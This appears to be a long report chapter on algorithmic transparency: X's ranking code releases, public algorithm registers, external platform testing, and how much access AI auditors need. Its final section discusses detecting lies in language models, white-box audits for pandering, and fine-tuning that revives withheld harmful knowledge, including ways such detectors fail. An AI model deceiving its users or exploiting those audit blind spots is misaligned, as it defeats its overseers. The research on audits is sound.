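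One example is a paying subscriber's reply that the system may recommend to someone who doesn't follow that subscriber. The code shows that the reply must be less than 48 hours old. An outside model that nobody can inspect then scores it. Two multipliers of 0.75 together reduce the score to about 56% of its original value, but X can override these defaults. Finally, if X has switched the filters on, the system removes the reply when Grok has labelled it as spam, though the release includes no definition of spam.

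They found 13 dead ends, which cover most of what decides how a post is treated. For instance, all 30 ranking weights default to zero, so the published settings would give every post a weighted sum of zero.

The audit still produced some findings:

- The explicit boosts for paying subscribers have disappeared or survive only in code that no longer runs. The ranking model still receives each author's subscriber status, with unknown effect.
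- Grok can label posts as politically left, right or neutral. A comment in the code states that the label does not affect recommendations, and nothing in the release contradicts it. But the system can also record how many posts of each kind a given user saw, and outsiders can't tell whether X has turned that recording on.
- Old code refers to 36 settings that no longer exist. A hasty reader could easily have accused X of using mechanisms that it had abandoned.

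These findings are modest, but an investigator can use them to decide exactly what to ask for. For example, a regulator could ask X to score the same posts with and without the subscriber badge, rather than ask whether it favours paying users.

The August 2026 release let outsiders learn more. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), a blog post by Clayton Bax, examined the code that detects coordinated spam in replies. That code skips threads whose original author has fewer than 1,000 followers. It also exempts accounts with a high internal reputation score and accounts with a grey badge, which X gives to government bodies and officials. X's announcement had not mentioned these policy choices. The post is one person's reading of the code on one day, but anyone can repeat the analysis.

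Regular releases also make changes visible. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Peter Mick used an AI model to help compare versions and reported that the weight for a predicted "not interested" reaction had changed from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. A like has a weight of 0.708, so that reaction now cancels out almost 79 likes. Mick also found a new rule against posts that fish for replies, but could not confirm that it was active because one switch is still private.

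Researchers can also use the published code to test other designs. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranker, trained it on posts about the 2024 US election, and simulated how posts from unreliable sources would spread under different scoring rules. Changing the weights barely reduced the spread and sometimes increased it. The spread fell when the system held a post back until the model predicted it would draw enough replies and quotes, which take more thought than a like. X's own models were not available, so the result applies to a type of design and reveals little about what X's users saw.

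All of this assumes that the published code is the code X runs. In July 2026 Musk promised to open the entire codebase and invite outside reviewers to check that it matched the live system, according to the TechNews (Taiwan) article *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). That check would be more useful than publishing another hundred thousand lines of code. X could also publish a sealed record of its live settings every day, using the method Kroll and colleagues proposed, so that a regulator could later confirm which settings had been in force.

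### Registers of government algorithms

Governments have mostly published descriptions of their systems instead of code. The Dutch national algorithm register, which opened in December 2022, is among the largest collections of these descriptions. Each entry has three parts. The first gives the system's name, the responsible body, its status and any impact assessments. The second covers the system's purpose, legal basis and risks, the reasons for using it, and the role humans play. The third describes the data, the technical method and the supplier.

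If Spain had such a register, households that were refused the electricity discount could learn from BOSCO's entry that software had made the decision and which data it used. The entry would not reveal the errors Civio found, because officials can't describe errors they don't know about. A register would be more useful if each entry had to include results, such as how many people the system rejects and how many of them win on appeal. New York City comes closer to this by requiring employers to publish bias audits of hiring software.

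The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard also calls for a short explanation for the public, followed by a longer technical record. The technical record covers who is responsible, how the tool affects decisions, what data it uses, how well it performs and what could go wrong. The standard applies to tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with people directly.

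Officials have left many systems out of both registers. The Netherlands Court of Audit, in *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), counted 433 AI systems at 70 public bodies, many of them still experiments, and found about 5% of the systems in the register. The British government made its standard mandatory for ministries in February 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records existed by January 2025. The missing entries matter especially because a body with a troublesome system has the most reason to put off describing it. Legislators could forbid agencies to use a system until its entry is public. China also makes companies register certain algorithms, but its register mainly serves the regulator.

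Canada attaches consequences to its disclosures. Since 2020, federal departments that automate decisions about people have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. It works like this:

1. The department answers 65 questions about risk, for example whether the decision is reversible and whom it affects. Each answer carries points, and the total is the raw impact score.
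2. It answers 41 questions about precautions, such as consulting experts and testing for bias, which produce a separate mitigation score.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.
4. It expresses the result as a percentage of the highest possible impact score. Up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

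The level determines the safeguards. The system may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

The 15% deduction can therefore change which rules apply. A system with a raw score of 56% is at Level III, but with enough precautions its score falls to 56 × 0.85 = 47.6%, which is Level II, and the department no longer needs a human to decide. Some of those precautions may reduce the danger, but the department gets the deduction for reporting them, whether or not they have worked. The department also scores itself. Publication is the main check on this, because readers can dispute specific answers, such as a claim that the decision is easily reversible.

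In 2024 Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University published a register of 303 automated tools in Canadian government, compiled from public sources and information requests. The government's official site then had fewer than twenty impact assessments. Many of the 303 tools need no assessment because they do not make or support decisions about individuals, but the gap suggests that outsiders who want a full list may have to make their own.

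### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch court case shows what can happen when a government refuses to publish enough about how a system works. SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, combined records from tax, benefits and other agencies and flagged people to be investigated for possible fraud. The law let it use 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and education. The government used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods without telling people that the system had analysed their data. It also kept the risk model secret, arguing that people would otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection.

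Several civil society groups and a trade union federation sued. The government told the court that SyRI was a fairly simple system that compared data and did not use self-learning methods. The judges replied that they could not check this. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI because it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal.

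The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud is a legitimate aim, but held that the law failed to strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy. Too little about the system could be verified, and the safeguards were too weak for so much data. Using SyRI only in certain neighbourhoods created a risk of discrimination, and without seeing the model the judges could not tell whether the government had dealt with that risk. The court did not find that the model was inaccurate or discriminatory.

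This makes the party that chose secrecy bear the consequences. The reasoning is hard to apply to a company like X because the Convention binds states. But the judgment gives public bodies a strong reason to publish a decent description voluntarily, or at least to show the model to a judge in confidence.

### When disclosure invites gaming

The Dutch government's worry that people will adjust their behaviour is the most common objection to disclosure, and it is sometimes justified. Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argued in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that people can game a system in fewer situations than officials and companies tend to assume. Whether they can depends on what the system measures and how easily people can fake it.

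Let *b* be what a favourable decision is worth to someone, and *c* the cost of faking the input without changing the fact it stands for. Gaming pays when *c* is smaller than *b*. If the operator catches a fraction *q* of the fakes and imposes a penalty *F* on each, gaming pays only when

*c* + *qF* < (1 − *q*)*b*.

The lender from the previous section gave points for years at an address and for never missing a payment. An applicant who knows this can easily write "18 years" on the form, whether or not it is true, unless the lender checks. The payment record comes from a credit bureau, and applicants usually improve it by paying on time, which is what the lender wants, so publishing that criterion does no harm and might do some good. Publishing BOSCO's rules also carried little risk, because its main input is income, which the state can check against tax records.

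A spammer who has the exact instructions for X's spam detector can rewrite a message until it gets through, and each attempt takes almost no effort. It therefore seems reasonable that X left those instructions out of the August 2026 release "to reduce gameability", the reason given in its code. Its reason for removing the ranking weights in January looks weaker, because it published them seven months later and has kept updating them since.

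X's new rule against posts that fish for replies also shows that an operator can respond to gaming without hiding its weights. Once people know that replies carry a high weight, they have an incentive to write posts that provoke them. Instead of hiding the weight again, X chose to stop counting predicted replies for such posts, if the rule is in effect. Narayanan argued in 2023 that platforms can detect gaming and make their systems harder to game, although this takes engineers, and Twitter had just dismissed many of its own.

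Nobody outside the government could judge whether disclosure would have helped people game SyRI, because its indicators were secret. If one indicator had been unusually low water use, people could have defeated it by running a tap, but if most had come from tax and employment records, faking them would have been difficult and often a crime. An agency that wants secrecy should have to justify it separately for each input. The EU's 2019 regulation on platforms' dealings with business users offers a useful standard. It lets a platform withhold information about ranking if disclosure would, "with reasonable certainty", enable people to deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results, so a vague fear of gaming would not be enough.

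### Who reads the disclosures

Very few users read what companies publish. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to software shops and found that only one or two in a thousand opened the licence agreement. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and nearly all missed a clause in the terms of service requiring them to hand over their first-born child as payment.

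Platforms place their Article 27 statements in the same kind of document, so there is little reason to expect more people to read them. That is a serious problem if the statements are meant to inform each user, but less so if a consumer group or journalist reads them on everyone's behalf. Such readers would find precise weights more useful than plain language.

AI models have made technical disclosures easier to use. Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) reports that Coleman suggested users give X's code and their own account data to a language model and ask what affects their posts. X is testing the tool that supplies the labels, using a random group of accounts that are at least a year old. Bekavac and Mayer also used an AI model to trace references through the code, but they checked every claim about the code themselves. Ordinary users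 are unlikely to do that, and may get a confidently worded answer about code that X no longer runs.

There is less evidence about feeds without profiling. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for about three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, so many people may find such a feed duller. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. The researchers assigned the feed, so the experiment does not measure how many people would choose it.

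Platforms know how many users have switched feeds, but the DSA does not require them to publish the figure. A low number would also be hard to interpret while companies can hide the option or reset users' choices, as the Amsterdam court found Meta had done. Regulators could ask for the share of users who open the menu, the share who then switch, and the share still using the other feed a month later. If many people switch but few stay, probably either they dislike the feed or the app has switched them back, and regulators could quickly find out which by using a test account.

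## Testing a system from outside

Anyone who can use a service can test it, even if the operator publishes nothing. American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, showed travel agents flights from many airlines. Agents and rival airlines noticed that the first flight listed was often an American Airlines flight that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Two government bodies investigated, and the company's president told Congress that favouring its own flights was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 regulators ordered the operators of such systems to tell anyone who asked how flights were ranked.

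The agents had an easier job than today's testers because SABRE did not personalise its list. An odd result in a modern feed may come from the user's location, history or device, so testers need a design that separates the cause they suspect from the others.

### Seven ways to test

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), which recounts the SABRE story, describes five ways of examining online platforms. They are modelled on a method that US housing officials developed in the 1970s, when they sent out testers who differed in race and compared how landlords treated them. The five come first in this table, followed by two that researchers have added since.

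| Design | What the tester does | What it can show | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Reads the program | Rules that somebody wrote down | Code that no longer runs; bias that comes from the data |
| User survey | Asks people what they saw | How the system treats different kinds of real users | Poor memory; differences in how people use the service |
| Scraping | Sends automated requests and saves the answers | What is publicly visible, on a large scale | A script may get different results from a person |
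| Sock puppets | Runs artificial accounts that differ in one respect | Whether that difference changes the output | Location, device and timing; the platform may spot fake accounts |
| Recruited users | Gets real people to carry out set tasks | How the output varies between real accounts | Each person's own history on the service |
| Data donation | Collects what volunteers saw on their own accounts | What people see in ordinary use | Volunteers may differ from other users |
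| Reordering extension | Changes the order of posts in volunteers' browsers | What a different ranking would do to people | The extension can't reach posts the platform never sent |

X's code releases showed the limits of reviewing code. Feeding data into the code can help. Sandvig and colleagues report that this was an important tactic for people studying Reddit's published ranking code, which even expert programmers disagreed about.

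It is hard to establish causes by surveying users. If poorer people report worse search results, the search engine may be treating them differently, or they may be searching for different things. Sandvig and colleagues also warned that people's reports of their own behaviour can be wrong up to half the time when they feel social pressure to answer a certain way.

Scraping works well for public material. A journalist at *The Atlantic* requested one Netflix page after another and found that the company sorted films into 76,897 genres. Scraping can also reveal a cause if the tester varies one thing at a time. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched Google for people's names. The ads beside the results were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record when the name sounded Black, according to Penn HCI's teaching slides, *AI Auditing*. The test showed that the name mattered, but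 not whether the advertiser had chosen the wording or Google's software had learned which ads people clicked.

Sock puppets give the tester the most control. TheirTube uses six of them to show how YouTube's recommendations differ for people with different political views. Six accounts are too few to measure how common those differences are. Sandvig and colleagues preferred recruited users, mainly because a real person using a website is less likely to break computer misuse law than a script posing as one.

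Data donation doesn't rely on users' memory, because software records what appeared on their screens. The news organisation The Markup paid Facebook users to browse through a special program, and found that Facebook still recommended political groups after promising to stop. CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University, told the British regulator Ofcom in *Comments on Ofcom's Call for Evidence on Researcher Access* that collecting a robust sample takes a lot of money and time. In Europe, many donations rely on GDPR access requests. The ODI, a British institute that studies data policy, has warned that the Digital Omnibus could curtail this kind of research.

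### One test from question to conclusion

Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University in Boston, planned to test job sites such as LinkedIn and Monster for discrimination. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), they intended to create profiles for fictitious job seekers, post fictitious jobs, and compare how the sites ranked the candidates. A simplified version, with invented results, could go like this:

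1. **Ask a narrow question.** Does the site show women among the first ten candidates less often than men with the same qualifications?
2. **Write the profiles.** Prepare a stock of realistic CVs and toss a coin to decide whether each gets a man's or a woman's first name. Use many names, because a single one might also suggest age or class.
3. **Keep other things equal.** Post all the jobs from the same city, and alternate between men and women so that neither group gets all the Monday mornings. Enter only one test profile for each job, since two would compete for the same ten places.
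4. **Record the outcome.** Save each results page and note whether the profile is in the first ten.
5. **Compare the groups.** Suppose 289 of 1,443 men (20%) and 231 of 1,443 women (16%) make the first ten.

The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 6.8. If names had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in about one in 200 such tests. The tester can reasonably conclude that the names affected the site's ranking.

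The test doesn't measure how much worse real women do, because their CVs differ from men's in other ways. Like other tests of inputs and outputs, it doesn't show the cause, but a regulator would have good grounds to demand the site's training data and ranking records.

Platforms constantly run experiments on their users, as Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, citing a conference talk. A tester with two accounts could easily mistake one of these experiments for discrimination. With thousands of profiles, random assignment spreads the experiments roughly evenly across the two groups being compared.

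Fake job listings can also waste real people's time. Wilson and Mislove planned to state in every listing and profile that it was fake. This label might lower a profile's ranking, but it would affect men and women alike.

### How many trials a test needs

The figure of 1,443 comes from a standard formula for comparing two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

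Here *n* is the number of trials in each group. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For rates of 20% and 16%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1344) / 0.04² = 7.84 × 0.2944 / 0.0016 ≈ 1,443

The test therefore needs 2,886 trials in total. Even then, it has a one in five chance of missing a true 4-point difference, so a negative result does not clear the operator. Smaller differences take many more trials to detect because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Rates of 20% and 18% require 6,029 trials per group.

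The formula assumes that trials are independent. They are not if the tester enters the same profile for ten jobs, because a site that ranks a profile low once will probably do so again. To correct for this, multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per account and *ρ* measures how alike one account's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten trials per account and a *ρ* of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and each group needs 2,742 trials from 275 accounts. With fifty trials per account, each group needs 8,514 trials from 171 accounts. Adding more trials per account reduces the number of accounts needed by less and less, and never below 145. In a feed, repeated use also changes what the tester is measuring, since each click gives the system more data about the account.

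Personalisation further raises the number of trials needed because a system may treat only some people badly. Suppose the site disadvantages women by 4 percentage points in one occupation out of four and treats everyone equally in the rest. A test spread evenly across all four would find an average gap of 1 point, and detecting a difference between 20% and 19% takes about 24,600 trials per group. A tester who suspects the right occupation can study it alone with 1,443 trials per group. Reading complaints and talking to users before creating any accounts is therefore worthwhile.

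### Experiments on live feeds

Researchers can run experiments on X's feed without the company's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder American users' feeds in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025.

Whenever a participant opened the "For You" feed, the extension sent the feed's posts to the researchers' server. A language model there checked the political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post with at least four. The extension showed the participant the reordered feed after a delay of about three seconds.

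In the summer of 2024, before the US presidential election, 1,256 people completed the experiment. After three days with no changes, the researchers altered the feeds of randomly chosen participants for a week. The extension moved flagged posts far down the feeds of some people in a group of 727, and added extra flagged posts to the feeds of some people in another group of 529. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with people whose feeds stayed the same, those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 points warmer, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder.

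Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with three years or more of change in American attitudes. That comparison is generous, because they took the final measurement the day after the experiment and the effects may not have lasted. The 95% confidence interval for the first effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be tiny. The changes to the feed had no detectable effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X, which weakens the argument that a calmer feed would shrink the company's audience.

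The experiment tested a ranking that the researchers had designed, whereas *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026) tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither party loyalty nor hostility between the parties changed detectably.

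Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. That could explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes in their experiment on Facebook and Instagram. It also suggests that the DSA's option to leave a profiled feed may do little for people who have used one for years. However, the people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the other users in ways the survey did not capture.

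The result about Trump is less certain than it looks. By the formula above, a test needs about 870 people per group to reliably detect a difference between 19.6% and 25.2%, but this comparison had only 580 and 626. Small studies that find an effect often overestimate its size. The combined measure of 0.12 is better evidence because it draws on many questions.

Some participants also ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% in the algorithmic ones. The researchers had about 268,500 posts from each type of feed, and their calculations accounted for the tendency of posts from the same person's feed to be alike. The figures are from 2023, and X has since replaced its ranking system.

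### What testers risk

Most of these designs can breach a platform's terms of service, which commonly forbid fake accounts and automated data collection. The platform can close the tester's accounts or sue for breach of contract. American testers have also had to worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization", and prosecutors have sometimes treated a breach of terms of service as unauthorized access.

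Sandvig, Wilson, Mislove and others challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2016. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. Websites can change their terms at any time, and the judge did not want to turn each site into "its own criminal jurisdiction". This made the planned research legal under the Act, so the court dismissed the constitutional claim without deciding it. The ruling does not bind other courts, and it left open whether a company could sue.

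In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It held that someone who is allowed into an area of a computer system does not break the law by entering it for a forbidden purpose. But it declined to say whether a contract alone can put an area off limits. According to the Knight Institute's *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (2022), it is also unclear whether getting around a limit on the number of requests would violate the Act. The Justice Department has promised not to prosecute good-faith security research, as CyberScoop reports, but a test for racial bias may not qualify.

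Companies that lose in court can rewrite their contracts. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group that had scraped public posts. According to the Knight Institute, a federal court dismissed the case because the only damages X could identify came from the group's speech, which the US constitution protects. X then changed its terms to set fixed damages for large-scale collection, which would spare it from proving a loss. In Europe, the DSA gives some researchers a right to public data, but Tech Policy Press' *The UK’s Opportunity to Lead on Social Media Transparency* describes the legality of public-interest scraping under the Act as ambiguous.

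A platform can seriously hinder outside research without suing anyone. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers installed to record the ads Facebook showed them. The recordings showed that Facebook's official archive had missed tens of thousands of political ads. Facebook ordered the researchers to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021.

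Edelson told The Markup that the extension kept working. The ban did shut down the NYU team's other tools, which relied on Facebook's official archive and included one that civil society groups used to monitor misinformation. Facebook could not easily stop the volunteers, but it could withdraw the data it controlled. Platforms have since closed several official data tools, so researchers depend more on outside tests.

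### The platforms' privacy argument

Clark (2021), in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, set out Facebook's case that the extension collected usernames, profile links and some non-public information, including data about people who had never installed it. Clark added that Facebook had offered the NYU team an official data set on how advertisers targeted their ads, which the team declined. The Knight Institute pointed out that this data set covered only the three months before the 2020 election, so it was no help with current ads.

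The concern behind this argument is serious, because a platform that lets anyone collect data cannot be sure where the data will end up. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, got the data of millions of Facebook users from an academic's app. In 2018 the Knight Institute asked Facebook to make an exception for public-interest research. After several months Facebook refused, saying it could not tell honest uses from dishonest ones.

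Facebook's privacy argument against NYU's Ad Observer was weak. Mozilla's *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* reports that Mozilla reviewed the extension twice before recommending it, and found that it collected ads and information about their targeting, but no personal posts or details about users' friends. Clark had linked the ban to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order requiring Facebook to protect privacy. Levine (2021) replied for the agency, in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research. In *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research*, Tech Policy Press conceded that Ad Observer had increased Facebook's legal risk, but noted that the same was true of every business that Facebook allowed to use its data.

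The argument is stronger against an extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues used, which sent whole feeds to an outside server, including posts by people who had not agreed to take part. But the company being tested is a poor judge of whether the research is worth the intrusion. An ethics committee or a privacy regulator could require testers to delete names early, keep the data secure and publish only totals.

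### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour would protect testers from legal action if they met certain conditions. The Knight Institute drafted one for the United States that covers automated collection, data donation and research accounts. A project would have to aim to inform the public about a matter of public concern, protect users' privacy, and avoid misleading users or materially burdening the platform. Anyone could rely on it, with or without academic credentials.

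The draft safe harbour has two weaknesses. A platform could still sue, and the tester would have to prove in court that the project qualified, which few researchers can afford. The draft also forbids testers to give their data to a government body. That restriction guards against surveillance, but read literally, it would stop a tester from giving a regulator evidence of discrimination. US senators put a nearly identical safe harbour into their draft Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. The bill has returned to the Senate, according to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026).

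In September, Smart Data Research UK's *Final report* (2026) announced a British taskforce's proposals, of which Boutopoulou was lead author. The taskforce wants regulators to issue clearer guidance on public-interest scraping soon, with a statutory safe harbour to follow. Guidance is quicker to write than a statute, but it cannot stop a company from suing for breach of contract.

People who test AI models face similar risks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) called on developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts, and argued that the developer should not be the only judge of good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

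HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a standard commitment in January 2026. Firms that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to relax some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party sues them. The commitment is voluntary and covers only a firm's own systems, so a developer that expects embarrassing results can decline to adopt it.

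## Deciding how much access an auditor gets

An outside tester sees what any user sees. An auditor whom the operator lets in, voluntarily or as required by law, can see much more, including the model's internal calculations, its training data and the results of the operator's own tests. Auditors tend to ask for as much access as they can get, while operators worry about trade secrets and personal data. The dispute is easier to settle once someone has written down what the audit should find out, because some questions need little inside access and others need a lot.

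### What each kind of access can establish

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguished several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and later work on audits has largely kept their terms.

An auditor with black-box access can send a system inputs and see its outputs. A single bad output proves that a failure exists, but the auditor can't prove that a failure is absent, since nobody can try every input. The auditor also can't see which part of a product is at fault. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, for example, the model may have learned to refuse or a separate filter may have caught the request, and a black-box auditor can't test one without the other.

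Even black-box access is more useful when the operator cooperates. The auditor needs no fake accounts and can examine a model before its release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor with only the public version may hit a query limit before the results become statistically significant. The operator can also switch off the filters so that the auditor can see how the model behaves without them.

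Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model answers "no" to a yes-or-no question. With black-box access, the auditor has to ask several hundred times and count the answers, whereas an auditor who can see the probabilities can get the figure from one query.

White-box access covers everything inside the model, so the auditor can read the weights, record the *activations* (the numbers the model computes between input and output) and train the model further. Casper and colleagues argue that this access makes the search for failures much more efficient, because the auditor can calculate which small change to an input would push the model hardest towards a bad output. Further training also reveals dormant abilities, such as harmful knowledge that developers have trained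 the model to withhold. Training on a few new examples can bring that knowledge back, so the auditor can test whether it is still there.

White-box access can also provide some evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. If a white-box auditor finds that nothing in the activations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, the model probably can't adapt its answers to their politics. Finding such a difference is less informative, because a model may represent users' politics internally without adapting its answers to them.

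Outside-the-box access covers information about how people built and used the system, such as documentation, code, training data and internal test results. It is independent of the other kinds of access, so an auditor might have all the weights but no documents, or the reverse. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse, that others had overlooked. Internal reports can also show what a developer knew about a problem and what it did next, which an auditor couldn't learn from the weights.

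How long an auditor has access also matters. Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of access, and note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor could easily learn less from three days with the weights than from a month of black-box queries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to internals, training data and internal test results as "currently highly limited", and even black-box access usually depends on the developer's goodwill.

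### When deeper access pays off

Casper and colleagues showed which techniques each kind of access allows, but did not measure how much that access improves audits. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured this by training small neural networks to carry out audits. They varied how much of the audited model each network could see, how many queries it got and how large the network itself was.

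One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing more of the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while making more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can estimate better with more outputs.

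Detecting lies in the replies of four large language models gave a different result. Goyal and colleagues scored each detector by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1:

| What the detector learned from | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 replies, text and word probabilities at most | 0.90 |
| 100 replies, plus the activations of one internal layer | 0.92 |
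| 3,000 replies, plus the activations of one internal layer | 0.98 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An operator could give auditors that layer and many replies, and keep the rest of the model private. Access to internals mattered most in a third task, telling whether a reported answer was the model's answer to the question. Detectors given only the output did no better than guessing on this task.

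These results have large caveats. The models in the first and third tasks were tiny classifiers with five inputs and artificial data. The lie detectors learned from models instructed to lie, and when Goyal and colleagues tried the best-equipped detectors on other kinds of lies, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, more access made the detectors worse, probably because they had learned the peculiarities of their training examples. A white-box test that finds no deception may therefore rule out only one familiar type.

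In 2021 Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated. Goyal and colleagues' findings support something close to Google's position for gaps between groups but contradict it for lies. The findings have no bearing on what a developer knew or which data it used.

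### Matching the question to the access

The table gives the least access that is likely to answer some common audit questions. More access may still make the work faster.

| Audit question | Least access likely to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the system select one group less often than another? | Black-box with many queries, or the operator's totals for each group |
| Can the system fail badly? | Black-box, since one example proves it |
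| Does the model cause the failure, or a filter around it? | Black-box, with the filters switched off |
| Is a language model's reply a lie? | Grey-box: activations from one layer, plus many replies already known to be true or false |
| Does the model retain harmful knowledge that its developer tried to remove? | Permission to train the model further, without a copy of the weights |
| Is a type of failure unlikely even on inputs that nobody has tried? | White-box, and the answer will still be uncertain |
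| Does a criterion that hurts one group predict anything useful? | Outside-the-box: records of what happened after past decisions |
| Did the operator know about a problem? | Outside-the-box: internal test reports and documentation |
| Did the audited model make the decisions people received? | Logs, plus either the model or a cryptographic proof |

The lender that refused recent immigrants six times as often as other applicants shows why the deepest access isn't always the most useful. A black-box audit would reveal the disparity. Access to the model's weights would add almost nothing, because the scoring rule has only a couple of factors. To decide whether the disparity is justifiable, the auditor needs the lender's repayment records, because only they can show whether people who have moved recently repay less often.

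The form of the data also affects what an auditor can find. *Access Denied* (2025) tested ways of giving auditors data without exposing individuals. Group totals with a little random noise added to protect privacy still gave accurate measures of disparity. Synthetic data, invented records that imitate the real ones, systematically hid disparities, even when a state-of-the-art generator produced it. Auditors therefore have reason to be wary of an operator that offers a large synthetic dataset in place of a few real totals. Real individual records are best for finding out how a bias arises, but they create the greatest privacy risk.

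### Keeping the operator's secrets

An auditor can examine a model closely without taking a copy of it, for example through a restricted interface. The auditor writes a test, the operator's computers run it on the model, and the auditor receives only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. OpenAI offered a limited commercial version when it let customers train GPT-3.5 further without seeing its weights. The auditor can also develop a test on a mock model with mock data, then submit it to run on the real model and data.

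The results can leak secrets too. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting developers object to specific requests, with a process for adjudicating the objections. A regulator or independent expert should decide, since otherwise the operator could veto any test it disliked. Casper and colleagues also admit that nobody has yet worked out how to make such an interface comprehensive, flexible and secure at once.

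Auditors can also work in a secure room on the operator's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes a similar approach, with more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire, a ban on wireless connections, escorts and a record of every file the visitor opens. The operator can also use that record to see what the auditor suspects, so it would be better for a third party to hold it and release it only after a leak.

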